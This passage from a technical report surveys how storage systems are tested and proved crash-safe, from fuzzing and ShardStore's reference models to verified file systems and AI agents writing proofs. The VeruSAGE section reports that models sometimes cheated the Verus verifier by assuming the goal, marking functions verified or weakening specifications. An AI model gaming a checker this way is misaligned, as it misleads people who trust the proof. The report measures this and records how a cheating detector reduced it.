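The team counts the first three rows as 157 new bugs and lists the POSIX violations separately. By publication, developers had confirmed 125 of the bugs and fixed 89. A fuzzer that detected only crashes and memory errors would have missed the 34 bugs in the second and third rows. The developers' own checks are usually switched off in production because they slow the system down, so those faults would have gone unreported there too.

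The memory checker ran on eight file systems and the developers' checks on only four, so the table doesn't show that memory errors are more common than silent faults. Silent faults are also harder to trigger. Among the bugs that needed any file operations, one or two calls were enough to trigger 57% of the memory errors but only 21% of the others.

A checker can also guide the search. Hydra saves each input that makes a checker report a failure and generates more like it. In 12-hour runs with this feedback, the three checkers for silent faults found 23 distinct bugs and violations. When Kim and colleagues turned the feedback off and checked the inputs that coverage alone had selected, they found 10. Coverage is a poor guide to silent faults because a wrong result often comes from running already-covered code in a new order.

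SymC3 emulates each call and works out every state that the file system may recover to after a crash. Comparing with a single reference copy can cause false alarms. If a program resizes a file several times without calling fsync and the system then crashes, any of those sizes may be correct afterwards, but the reference copy contains only the last. Kim and colleagues report that CrashMonkey and ACE raised about 31,000 false alarms on btrfs for this reason, while SymC3 raised none. The extra work slows Hydra from 104 tests a second to 11.4.

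Hydra found eight crash bugs in ordinary Linux file systems, all outside ACE's limits. Two took four or five core operations to trigger, and the other six required operations such as chmod, which changes a file's permissions, or conditions such as a second open file. The other three crash bugs it found were in FSCQ and Yxv6, two formally verified file systems.

### What happens to a fuzzer's reports

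Google runs syzkaller continuously on the Linux kernel through a service, syzbot, that publishes every failure. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) followed 6,946 of these bugs from the first crash to the fix. They include memory errors, data races (two threads using the same memory at once, with at least one changing it), hangs and kernel warnings. Each had a symptom that a machine could recognise without knowing what the code was for, so the collection provides little evidence about bugs that leave files with wrong contents.

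The median bug took 35 days to fix, but the mean was 138 days because about 13% took more than a year and the slowest took seven and a half years. For ext4, the median was 85 days. Hangs took a median of 111 days, whereas null-pointer errors, which usually show where the fault is, took 26. These figures understate the delay because they exclude unfixed bugs.

Developers spent little of this time typing, since the median fix changed five lines in one file. Where Bai and colleagues could reconstruct the whole history, about half of the delay came before anyone posted a patch, and a third came after the fix was merged, while syzbot confirmed that the failure was gone. At least 4% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection.

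Language models did not help much with repairing difficult crashes. Bai and colleagues gave 80 such crashes to 11 combinations of model and method, including recent coding agents, and the best combination repaired five. The models couldn't compile and rerun their patches in this experiment, so they might do better in practice.

To test a repair, a developer or a model needs a reproducer, a small program that triggers the failure again. Syzbot had no reproducer for 26.7% of the fixed bugs. The share was 44.7% for concurrency bugs, because repeating the same calls doesn't repeat the timing.

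### ShardStore and its one-percent model

Hydra's checkers rely on existing rules, such as the POSIX standard. A new storage system has no such standard, so its developers have to write down what it should do. One way is to write a reference model, a much simpler program with the same interface. If the two programs give different results for the same input, at least one is wrong.

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon did this for ShardStore, a program that stores data on the disks of its S3 cloud service. ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust code and already held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. It stores each value under a key and finds values using an index on disk, which has a complicated structure that ShardStore reorganises in the background. The reference model of that index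 is a hash table, a standard structure in memory that maps each key to its value. Together, the reference models are about 1% as long as the implementation.

A test of the index works like this:

1. The test program generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading one, reclaiming unused space and restarting.
2. It applies the first operation to both ShardStore's index and the hash table.
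3. It compares the two results, and then checks that both hold the same keys and values.
4. It repeats this for every operation in the sequence.

Reclaiming space doesn't change the hash table, and it shouldn't change what the real index returns either. If the real index loses a key during reclamation, the comparison fails at that step.

The team makes reads more likely to request keys that the test has stored, because purely random operations would rarely do so and most of the effort would be wasted. It also favors sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before every release.

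Crashes and disk errors need a looser comparison, because ShardStore may then lose data that the hash table still holds. After a simulated disk error, a read may fail, but it must never return the wrong data. ShardStore also gives the caller an object that reports whether a change is durable yet. The test simulates a crash and then checks that every change reported as durable is still readable. It also checks that every change is reported as durable after a clean shutdown, because otherwise code that never reported anything as durable would pass.

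One of the faults this caught would have been very hard to find by reading the code. ShardStore writes data in chunks, each of which starts with a two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier. In the failing test, the last bytes of a chunk's closing identifier spilled onto a second disk page. A crash lost the second page but not the first. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk at the start of the second page and reported it as durable. By chance, the new chunk's marker matched the lost bytes of the old identifier, so the old chunk looked complete. The code that reclaims space skipped past the old chunk's apparent end, missed the start of the new chunk and discarded the new chunk.

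If exactly two bytes spill over, a random identifier has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the marker, and the crash must also happen at the right moment. The developer found the fault on their own machine before submitting the change for review. S3 keeps copies on several machines, so a loss on one of them would normally mean repair work for Amazon, not lost customer data.

The whole effort caught 16 faults before release, including some that ordinary tests had missed. That total includes faults in concurrent code, which the team checked separately with a tool that explores different orders of execution. The team had no effective automatic way to test crashes during concurrent operations. It also didn't test what happens when the disk is full, because it couldn't easily distinguish leaked space from normal overhead.

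### Runs that a developer can repeat

When a random test fails, the developer needs to reproduce the failure. ShardStore's test program records the operations and then removes them one at a time as long as the failure persists. In one case it reduced 61 operations, with nine crashes and 226 KB of writes, to six operations, with one crash and two bytes of writes. This works only if the same operations always give the same result. Bornholt and colleagues found that results can easily vary between runs. Rust's standard hash table, for example, lists its contents in a different order on each run.

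Deterministic simulation extends this control to a whole group of servers. The databases FoundationDB, which Apple owns, and TigerBeetle, which records financial transactions, are well known for using it. Their developers run all the servers of a test cluster in one process, with simulated versions of the clock, the network and the disks. A single random-number generator controls everything that would otherwise vary, such as which message arrives first, when a server restarts and which disk returns an error. The generator's starting number, called the seed, therefore determines the entire run. The simulator can also move the clock forward whenever all the servers are waiting, so hours of simulated operation take much less real time.

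If a fault appears in one run out of a million, a developer who adds a line of logging to investigate would need about a million more runs to see it again without the seed, but only one with it. A coding agent can likewise use the seed to rerun the failing case after each attempted repair.

The seed is less useful for confirming the repair. The repaired code may draw random numbers in a different order, so the old seed would produce a different run. A pass may then mean only that the failing sequence of events didn't occur. It is safer to record that sequence as a permanent test and also run many new seeds.

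As with crash tests, the result also depends on how the simulated disk behaves. A simulator built on PostgreSQL's old assumption about fsync would have let the retry succeed. A simulator also controls only the events that pass through it. FoundationDB and TigerBeetle can be simulated this way because each server does its work in a single thread. To reproduce the OpenZFS fault, a simulator would also have to control the timing of kernel threads, which is difficult to add to an existing kernel.

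### Faults that build up slowly

Starting every test from a clean state makes failures repeatable, but it also misses faults that depend on accumulated state. Wang and colleagues describe this as a basic mismatch between fuzzing and storage. Logs, indexes and free-space maps change over months of use, and some faults appear only after many rounds of background reorganisation or repeated recovery. The btrfs bug that needed 3,000 hard links is a mild example. Ten-call tests can't trigger it, however many are run, because the link count returns to zero each time.

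Hydra and Janus shorten the wait by starting from a disk image that has already been used, or looks as if it has. Wang and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because it is hard to generate many realistic old images. Random changes to metadata mostly produce damaged images rather than aged ones. ShardStore's tests instead include space reclamation as an ordinary operation, so even a short test sequence can reclaim space several times.

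The alternative is to run one system for a long time under a heavy load, as RocksDB's developers do with a stress-testing program. This reaches states that arise only after long use, but nothing guides the test towards the dangerous ones. When the system fails, the cause may have occurred millions of operations earlier.

### Tests written by language models

Language models have helped most with test inputs. The kernel fuzzer Syzkaller needs a description of every system call, and experts used to write them all by hand. Bai and colleagues report that KernelGPT now generates such descriptions.

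The fuzzer in *Breaking the Coupling* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks for data races by running two sequences of calls at the same time. Random sequences rarely interfere with each other, so it uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rewrite both together, for example so that one writes to a file while the other synchronises the file system that holds it. A random mutator supplies more inputs while the model is working. When two threads use the same memory within a short time of each other, a second stage repeats the run and delays the first thread to see whether the two accesses can happen at the same time.

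In three weeks on Linux 6.17, the fuzzer found 187 races, 59 of which the team judged harmful after reading the code. Of those, 22 could corrupt data in the file systems XFS, btrfs, F2FS and JFS. These totals are for the whole fuzzer and don't measure the model's contribution. A race detector also catches only a narrow class of bugs, so it can miss code that locks every access correctly but takes two steps in the wrong order.

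Models have made less progress with oracles. The closest example in Bai and colleagues' survey is KNighter, which uses a model to write checkers that search kernel source code for a known kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues expect learned models to flag unusual runs for a person to examine, but not to determine which results are correct.

A reference model may be the easiest oracle to let an AI write, because a person can still check it. ShardStore's reference models make up about 1% of its code, or about 400 lines, which would take two hours to review at 200 lines an hour. The implementation would take 200 hours. The test programs and the properties they check are longer than the models, at about 12% of the code. A person still needs to review the reference models, because an AI that wrote both them and the implementation could make the same mistake in each.

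### How much a billion clean runs prove

Suppose every test has the same unknown probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that N tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a long series of passes would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failure falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

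p ≈ 3 / N

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. After 30 million clean tests, roughly the scale of ShardStore's testing before a release, it could be as high as 1 in 10 million.

A team needs three billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one operation in a billion fails. At Hydra's full speed of 104 trials a second, that takes 334 days on one copy of the fuzzer, or 8 hours on a thousand. With the crash checker, Hydra runs 11.4 trials a second, so the same test takes more than eight years on one copy, or three days on a thousand. Large companies can run that many copies. But a one-in-a-billion fault isn't especially rare in storage, because a service that performs 10,000 writes a second would hit one about every 28 hours.

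The formula also assumes that the oracle recognises every failure, which is not true of most tests. If a checker detects only one failure in ten, the bound on the true rate is 30/N, and the team needs 30 billion trials. If the fuzzer checks only for crashes, no number of runs can bound the rate of silent corruption.

The trials must also resemble real use. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones and favors odd cases, so its runs are neither independent nor typical. This helps it find faults, but it means that 3/N doesn't reliably bound the failure rate users will see. Bornholt and colleagues tried copying the sizes and the mix of reads and writes from Amazon's real traffic, and found that it made no difference to their tests. But to estimate a failure rate, a team would need such realistic traffic, with crashes and disk errors occurring as often as they do in real use.

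The three billion trials apply to only one version of the code. A five-line change, the size of the median kernel fix, can introduce a new fault, so the count has to restart after each change unless there is some argument that the change is harmless.

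## How a file system is proved crash-safe

Developers prove that a file system is crash-safe by working through its code one step at a time. An engineer might argue on paper that a log is safe in the same way, but the developers' proof must be detailed enough for a proof checker to verify each inference.

### What a crash condition adds to a Hoare triple

Many such proofs use Hoare triples, written {P} code {Q}. A triple means that if the precondition P holds before the code runs, and the code finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a valid triple. If the postcondition of one step implies the precondition of the next, the two triples combine into one that covers both steps.

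A Hoare triple does not cover code that stops halfway, as in a power failure. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) adds a crash condition, which must hold at every point where execution could stop. FSCQ was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification that includes crashes.

The proof also needs a model of the disk that allows for a volatile cache. For each block, FSCQ's model keeps the last value written and a set of earlier values that may still be on the medium. A write adds the previous value to this set. A sync waits until the last value is on the medium, then empties the set. After a power failure, each block may hold its last value or any value in its set, regardless of what the other blocks hold. The proof can therefore describe every crash state of twenty unordered writes with twenty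 small sets, without listing each state.

### A logged write of two blocks

Suppose a file system must change block a from A to A′ and block b from B to B′, and a crash must leave either both changes or neither. Creating a file is such a case, because it changes both an inode and a directory. FSCQ's log has a header block that gives the number of valid entries and the address where each belongs. The header acts as the commit record, and a count of 0 means that the log is empty. The write takes eight steps:

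1. Write A′ and B′ to the log.
2. Sync.
3. Write a header with a count of 2 and the addresses of a and b.
4. Sync.
5. Write A′ to block a and B′ to block b.
6. Sync.
7. Write a header with a count of 0.
8. Sync.

After a crash, recovery reads the header and copies any entries listed there to their addresses. It then syncs, sets the count to 0 and syncs again.

The specification has three parts:

- **Precondition:** the log is empty, and a and b durably hold A and B.
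- **Postcondition:** the log is empty, and a and b durably hold A′ and B′.
- **Crash condition:** the disk is in a state from which recovery produces either A and B or A′ and B′.

To prove it, the developer shows that each step's precondition follows from the steps before it, that every state in which a step could stop satisfies the crash condition, and that the last step gives the postcondition. The possible crashes fall into four groups:

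| Time of the crash | Count in the header | Log entries | Blocks a and b | Result of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 | 0 | Anything | A and B | A and B |
| From step 3 until step 4 completes | 0 or 2 | A′ and B′ | A and B | A and B if the count is 0, A′ and B′ if it is 2 |
| From then until step 6 completes | 2 | A′ and B′ | Each old or new | A′ and B′ |
| After step 6 | 2 or 0 | A′ and B′ | A′ and B′ | A′ and B′ |

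The second row covers the commit record. Once the code has issued the write in step 3, the header's last value is 2, but the medium may still hold 0. Both cases are safe. If the count is 0, recovery ignores the log, and the code has not yet touched a or b. If the count is 2, recovery copies both log entries, which step 2 has already made durable. This argument relies on the drive writing the header either whole or not at all, which FSCQ's model assumes for every block.

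Without the sync in step 2, the model allows a state after step 3 in which the header holds 2 but a log entry still holds its old contents. Recovery from that state would copy garbage into block a, so the state doesn't satisfy the crash condition, and the developer cannot complete the proof.

### When the power fails again during recovery

Power often fails several times in a row, so recovery needs its own crash condition. Suppose recovery has copied A′ to block a when the power fails again. Block a may now be new while b is old, but the header still contains 2 and the log still holds both entries. The next recovery copies both blocks again and completes the update.

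Chen and colleagues prove that any number of crashes during recovery is harmless as long as one run eventually finishes. They give recovery a crash condition that implies recovery's precondition, so wherever recovery stops, the disk is in a state from which recovery may start again. A procedure with this property is idempotent, meaning that repeating it after a partial run gives the same final result as running it once.

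Recovery must sync the copies before it sets the count to 0. If it set the count first, a second crash could leave the count at 0, with block a updated but block b still old. The next recovery would treat the log as empty and do nothing. The log might still contain B′, but nothing would indicate that it was needed, and later transactions would overwrite it.

*Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2016) presents a verified version of the log from Arrakis, a research operating system, and compares it with the original. Recovery in the original was not idempotent, so a second crash during recovery could leave garbage in the log. The Arrakis developers confirmed the fault.

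The complete theorem covers both the write and recovery. If the write returns normally, both blocks hold their new values. If the system crashes and recovers, either both blocks hold their old values or both hold their new ones. Because the old values are acceptable only after a crash, an implementation can't satisfy the theorem by doing nothing.

### From two blocks to FSCQ

FSCQ runs every system call that changes the disk as one logged transaction. The code above the log works with a simpler imaginary disk, on which each block has exactly one value and writes happen in order. The developers could therefore prove most of the file system correct, including its directories and free-space maps, with little further reasoning about crashes.

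The specification for rename, the most complicated call, describes removing a file or directory from one place in a tree of names and attaching it at another. If rename succeeds, the new tree is on disk. If it returns an error, the tree is unchanged. If the system crashes during the call, either tree is possible. The NOVA bug that Chipmunk found, in which a file lost both its old and new names, would violate this specification.

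The proof took a lot of work. FSCQ contains 31,397 lines of code and proof, about ten times as many as the file system of xv6, a small teaching operating system whose file system has similar features. Part of the difference is general proof machinery that other projects could reuse. Several researchers worked on FSCQ for about a year and a half, mostly on specifications and proofs. The proof checker Rocq (then called Coq) took 11 hours to check the result.

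FSCQ was also about half as fast as ext4 when both had to log all data and make every call durable before it returned, mostly because FSCQ waits for the drive to sync four times per transaction and ext4 waits twice. In a mail-server test, delivering one message took ten transactions. At about 2.8 milliseconds per sync, FSCQ's forty syncs took 112 of the 118 milliseconds it needed per message. Ext4 needed 64 milliseconds. Ext4 is much faster in its usual mode, which doesn't make every call wait for the drive.

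FSCQ lacked that mode because it had no fsync. It also lacked hard links and support for multiple processors. *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* (Chen, Chajed and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, DFSCQ, the first file system with both a precise specification of fsync and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it.

### Refinement

Another way to state correctness is to compare the code with a much simpler program. The code refines the simpler program if the simpler program allows every behaviour of the code, including its behaviour in a crash. Amazon tests ShardStore against a hash table, using random sequences of operations to look for violations of this relation. A refinement proof shows that no sequence violates it.

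Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues define a version called crash refinement. Let f₀ be an operation in the specification and f₁ the code for it, starting from equivalent states s₀ and s₁ with the same input x. A crash schedule b records which writes took effect before the power failed, and r is the recovery procedure. The main condition is:

for every b₁ there is a b₀ such that r(f₁(s₁, x, b₁)) is equivalent to f₀(s₀, x, b₀)

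In the two-block example, f₀ changes both blocks in one indivisible step, so its schedule, b₀, is a single yes-or-no value. The code makes six block writes, and its schedule records whether each write reached the drive's cache and whether it then reached the medium, giving twelve yes-or-no values. Crash refinement requires every combination of the twelve to end, after recovery, in the state f₀ produces for one of the two values of b₀.

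Recovery must also be idempotent, and when nothing crashes, the code and the specification must give equivalent results. Without the second condition, code that always behaved as if it had crashed would pass.

### Letting a solver look for the proof

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues chose this definition partly because a computer can check it without a human-written proof. Their toolkit, Yggdrasil, translates the specification and the code into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Z3 searches for a starting state, an input and a crash schedule that together break refinement. If none exist, the code meets the specification. Otherwise, Z3 returns a concrete example of the failure.

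The team demonstrated this with a toy file system that one member wrote in less than four hours. Creating a file took five writes, each followed by a flush. An optimiser tried removing each flush and had Yggdrasil verify the code after each attempt. Within three minutes it had removed three of the five. When the team removed the flush before the last write, Yggdrasil reported a crash in which the file system's main record had reached the disk but the block it pointed to had not. It also gave the source line of each write.

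Yggdrasil's larger file system, Yxv6, has 1,500 lines of Python code, 250 lines of specification and five invariants about the disk layout. Verification took less than a minute and proved that, for any sequence of operations, the code is a crash refinement of a specification of files, directories and symbolic links.

The automation restricts how developers can write the code. Yggdrasil handles only single-threaded code, and every operation must have a bounded number of steps. Deleting a large file may require freeing any number of blocks, so Yxv6 first moves the file to a list of deleted files and reclaims its space later.

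A search for a free block could also take too many steps for the solver. Yxv6 leaves the search unverified and uses verified code to check that the block it returns is free. This protects existing data, but the file system may report that it is full when space is left.

The solver also couldn't handle the whole file system at once. The team divided it into five layers and proved each separately, using seven imaginary disks so that the solver could easily verify that a change to one part didn't affect the others. A further proof showed that these disks could be combined into one.

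A version that groups several calls into each commit ran 3 to 150 times as fast as FSCQ, and on average took no more than ten times as long as ext4 in its default mode. It allows up to 511 writes in a transaction instead of 10, which raised the verification time from under a minute to 1.6 hours on 24 cores.

### GoJournal and DaisyNFS

FSCQ and Yxv6 avoid concurrency, but a modern server's file system has to handle many requests at once. *GoJournal* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues) verifies a write-ahead log that lets several threads prepare changes, write them to the log and copy them to their final places at the same time. The system has 1,345 lines of Go code and 25,797 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code.

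Working on the proof exposed a race that the project's many unit tests had missed. To save disk writes, GoJournal replaced a waiting change with a newer change to the same block. But the logging thread might already have been writing the older change to disk, so the disk contents were unpredictable. The developers fixed this by marking which changes the logging thread had claimed and replacing only later ones.

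GoJournal guarantees that either all or none of an operation's changes survive a crash, provided that no two operations use the same data at once. A program that uses GoJournal must take the locks that ensure this, and its proof must show that it does. In a small file server that the GoJournal team built this way, only 44 of the 462 lines of code required reasoning about crashes.

Their next system, DaisyNFS, moves the locking into the transaction layer as well. Each transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it commits or is abandoned. In *Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (2022), Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues prove that the whole system is correct with concurrent operations and crashes if each operation is correct when it runs alone as a transaction and operations share data only through the transaction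 layer.

This theorem let the developers write the file-system operations in Dafny, a language whose verifier automates much of the proof but doesn't support concurrency. The operations have 4,051 lines of code and 6,787 lines of proof. One researcher produced the first usable version in three months. Later additions took days each. For example, supporting directories that span several blocks took five days, and reclaiming the space of deleted files took three.

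DaisyNFS is a server for NFS, a protocol that lets computers use files over a network. Its theorem guarantees that any series of requests and replies, even across crashes, could also have occurred with an ideal NFS server that handles each operation in a single step. The theorem does not guarantee that the server always replies, since every reply sent so far may be correct even if two operations are waiting forever for each other's locks. *Using dynamically layered definite releases for verifying the RefFS file system* (2024) presents the first concurrent file system with a machine-checked proof that also excludes such deadlocks.

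DaisyNFS was fast enough to be usable. In every benchmark, it reached at least 60% of the throughput of Linux's NFS server on ext4 set to log all data, and in many it reached about 90%. It does not support symbolic or hard links, or the NFS option that lets a client delay making writes durable.

### Crash rules for ordinary compilers and verifiers

Some researchers have tried to avoid specialised proof tools. *SquirrelFS* (2024) presents a file system for persistent memory that uses the Rust compiler to check the order of writes. The file system relies on typestate, a technique in which a variable's type records what has happened to the object it represents.

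For example, a new inode can have one type before its contents are durable and another afterwards. The function that adds a directory entry accepts only the second type, so code that skips making the inode durable will not compile. If the power fails after the inode is durable but before the entry is added, the worst result is an inode that no directory refers to. SquirrelFS orders every update so that the disk remains consistent without a log, a method its developers call synchronous soft updates.

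Building SquirrelFS took no verification expertise or changes to Rust, and it performed as well as or better than other persistent-memory file systems. But the types guarantee only that updates follow the ordering rules. A program could write the wrong length into an inode, make it durable in the right order and still compile. The ordering rules themselves could also be wrong, so the developers modelled the design separately in Alloy, a language for checking designs. They describe the approach as a middle ground between testing and full proof.

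*PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full proof but states crash safety in a form that more verifiers can handle. It puts a precondition on each write to storage, which requires the developer to prove that recovery will reach an allowed state whatever a crash during that write leaves behind. Only writes change what is on the medium, so proving this for every write covers every crash.

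In the two-block example, the condition on step 3 requires a proof that recovery gives the old blocks if the header holds 0 and the new ones if it holds 2. Without the sync in step 2, the second claim is false, so the verifier rejects the write. The theorem guarantees the same kind of crash safety as a crash condition, but the tool needs to support only ordinary preconditions. The work began when Microsoft's Azure Storage team was interested in a verified key-value store for persistent memory.

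### The cost of proofs written by people

The amount of proof people had to write varies widely between these projects. The table also includes BilbyFS, an earlier verified file system whose verification effort Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues cite.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BilbyFS, two operations | 1,350 | 13,000 | 9.25 person-months |
| FSCQ | 31,397 including proof | Included in the code figure | About 1.5 years for several researchers; 11 hours to check |
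| Yxv6 | 1,500 | None, but 250 lines of specification and 5 invariants | Under a minute to check |
| GoJournal | 1,345 | 25,797 | – |
| DaisyNFS, locking layer | 250 | 10,000 | – |
| DaisyNFS, file operations | 4,051 | 6,787 | 3 months for one researcher to reach a usable version; 4 minutes to check on a laptop |

DaisyNFS's file operations needed fewer than two lines of proof per line of code, but only because they run on top of GoJournal and the locking layer, where the ratio was more than ten times as high. People have to do that difficult reasoning only once, because another storage system could use the same transaction layer and avoid most of the work.

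At BilbyFS's rate, proving a large existing file system such as ext4, which has about 100,000 lines of code, would take roughly 57 person-years. This estimate assumes that the work grows in proportion to the code, which may be optimistic because ext4 has far more concurrency than BilbyFS. The ext4 developers would also have to repair the proof whenever they changed the code.

The work needed to make a change depends on which part of the file system it affects. When FSCQ's developers replaced synchronous disk writes with asynchronous ones, they had to change more than half of the log's code and proofs, but nothing above the log. Merging two fields in the log to save one sync took about 50 lines of code and 100 lines of proof. The people making such changes must understand the proof as well as the file system. According to LeBlanc and colleagues, earlier approaches to proving crash safety were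 complex and depended on forms of logic that most verifiers do not support natively.

Proofs remained rare in deployed file systems partly because of their cost and partly because the projects described here built new systems designed for verification. To benefit, people who already used ext4 or btrfs would have had to switch, often losing features and speed in exchange for protection from faults they might never have encountered. Ext4 had also been widely used for years. An AI-written file system has no such record, and its developers can design it for verification from the start.

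## Proofs written by AI agents

Most of the effort behind verified file systems such as FSCQ and GoJournal went into writing proofs by hand. Language models suit this work even though they make mistakes, because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs. Anyone relying on the result must read the theorem and its assumptions, but can skip the proof. In mid-2025, models could prove only the easier parts of an existing file system. By October 2026, AI agents (models that edit files and run tools on their own) had written more than a million lines of specifications and proofs for an operating-system kernel that includes a file system.

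### Searching for a proof one step at a time

In *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could prove theorems from FSCQ. They used a best-first tree search. The proof checker holds a proof state, which lists what the proof may assume and what it still has to show. A model suggests next steps, and each step that the checker accepts leads to a new state. The search continues from the most promising state until nothing remains to show.

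The models proved 38% of the sampled theorems and just over 57% of those whose human proofs were under 64 tokens long. Such theorems make up about 60% of FSCQ. If the sample had the same mix, the models proved only about one in ten of the theorems with longer human proofs. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these scores are out of date.

The same kind of search later did much better with small models trained for the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, worked on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose original verification took about 20 person-years. They replayed 26,081 of its theorems in the proof checker Isabelle and recorded the proof state before every step. This gave them 181,887 examples of a state and the step a human expert took next, which they used to train models with 1.7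 and 7 billion parameters. Their search repeats the first four of these steps:

1. The program picks up to five promising states, and the model proposes 128 next steps for each.
2. Isabelle runs every step. If it rejects one, the program tries a simple repair, such as replacing the name of a lemma (a helper theorem) that doesn't exist with the most similar name that does.
3. Other tools discard duplicate states and look for counterexamples. A state with a counterexample is a dead end because no proof of it can exist.
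4. The program ranks the remaining states by the average log probability that the model gave to the steps leading there.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, the program passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls conventional automatic provers.

The filtering in step 3 can save a lot of work. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps, and the filter removed nearly three quarters of the resulting states.

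Without the special training, the small models proved almost nothing. With it, the larger model proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. But the theorems this model proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The model proved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. In a sample of failed searches, about 61% of the rejected steps used a lemma, method or constant that did not exist.

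### VeruSAGE and its 849 tasks

In a tree search, a fixed program decides what to try next. An agent can instead read the error messages, look up lemmas and rewrite the whole proof. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on software written in Rust and verified with a tool called Verus. It used 849 tasks from eight projects by various research groups, including 63 tasks from a storage system for persistent memory.

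Each task is a single function or lemma in its own file. The file includes the definitions and specifications the task depends on but none of the original proofs, so a model cannot copy from a neighbouring proof. The average file, with the human-written proof restored, has 947 lines, more than half of which are specification.

In the "hands-off" setting, the researchers gave the model a general coding agent, Verus, a copy of its standard library, and a program that detects cheating. In the "hands-on" setting, a larger system made the model choose a strategy, such as induction or splitting into cases, and then apply it to one error at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model proved.

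| Model | Hands-off, all tasks | Hands-on, all tasks | Hands-off, storage | Hands-on, storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | 9.5% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 55% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | 78% | 71% |

Close guidance helped the weaker models but hindered the stronger ones, which did better when they could make large changes and test them at once. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.2 minutes and $5.61 per task in its best setting. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it also proved 83% of the tasks from an operating system whose code was not yet public.

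That operating system also had 25 functions that its developers had specified but not finished proving, and Sonnet 4.5 completed the proofs for 23. In a separate file of lemmas, it found five whose specifications needed changing, and human experts agreed with all five. One lemma stated that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest does not contain that element. This is false for the sequence [1, 1], so the lemma needed to require a sequence without duplicates. The model treated the statement as possibly false only after Verus had rejected several attempts to prove it.

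Models also tried to get past Verus without a proof. They told Verus to assume the property they were supposed to prove, marked a whole function as already verified, or replaced its specification with an easier one. Without a cheating detector, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With the detector available, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model.

All four models are more than a year old, so these scores too are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also left out much of the work of a real project, since the code was already correct and human experts had divided the overall goal into a specification for each function. Yang and colleagues had no evidence that models could divide the goal themselves.

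### A proof of the whole xv6 kernel

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project in which agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code proved the correctness of xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. People did much of the work of dividing the task into parts. The kernel runs on several processor cores at once, and its file system makes up about 30% of the code. It long predates the project and wasn't designed for verification.

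The proof is about the compiled kernel, the bytes that the processor runs, so it doesn't need to assume that the compiler is correct. It uses a detailed model of a computer whose processors use RISC-V, an open design. In this model, the disk reads and writes memory while the kernel runs, and the power can fail at any moment.

The main theorem concerns what a user sees on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands and behavior across restarts. For example, if the user writes the word "again" to a file and restarts the machine, a search of the file must still find the word. A separate theorem guarantees that the file system on disk stays consistent no matter which system calls run at the same time or when the power fails.

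The proof of crash safety tracks two versions of the disk's contents. D is what the disk would hold after recovery, and M is what the file system currently holds in memory. System calls change M. When the log's header reaches the disk and commits the changes, D becomes equal to M. Recovery changes what is physically on the disk, but not D.

M can be inconsistent in the middle of an operation. For example, xv6 deletes a file by removing its directory entry and then lowering its link count. xv6 therefore waits for all running operations to finish before it commits. In the proof, every inode locked for writing belongs to a running operation, so when no operation is running, no inode can be half-changed and M is safe to commit.

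This proof assumes less about the disk than FSCQ's did. FSCQ's model treated a block write as indivisible, but a block in xv6 covers two sectors, and the disk may write them in either order and lose power in between. The commit is still indivisible because the header's useful contents fit in its first 124 bytes, inside the first sector, and recovery reads no other part of the header.

The modelled disk also has a volatile cache, yet xv6 never flushes it, even before writing the commit record. The proof shows from the driver's code that the driver leaves the disk's flush feature off. Under the device's rules, the disk must then finish each write to the medium before it signals completion.

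### How a stuck proof leads to a bug

The proofs use concurrent separation logic, which is based on ownership. A function may read or change a memory location only while its proof owns that location, and two proofs cannot own the same location at once. A lock owns the data it protects. When a function takes the lock, its proof receives ownership of the data and must return it when the function releases the lock. While the function holds the lock, the proof can treat it as if nothing else were running.

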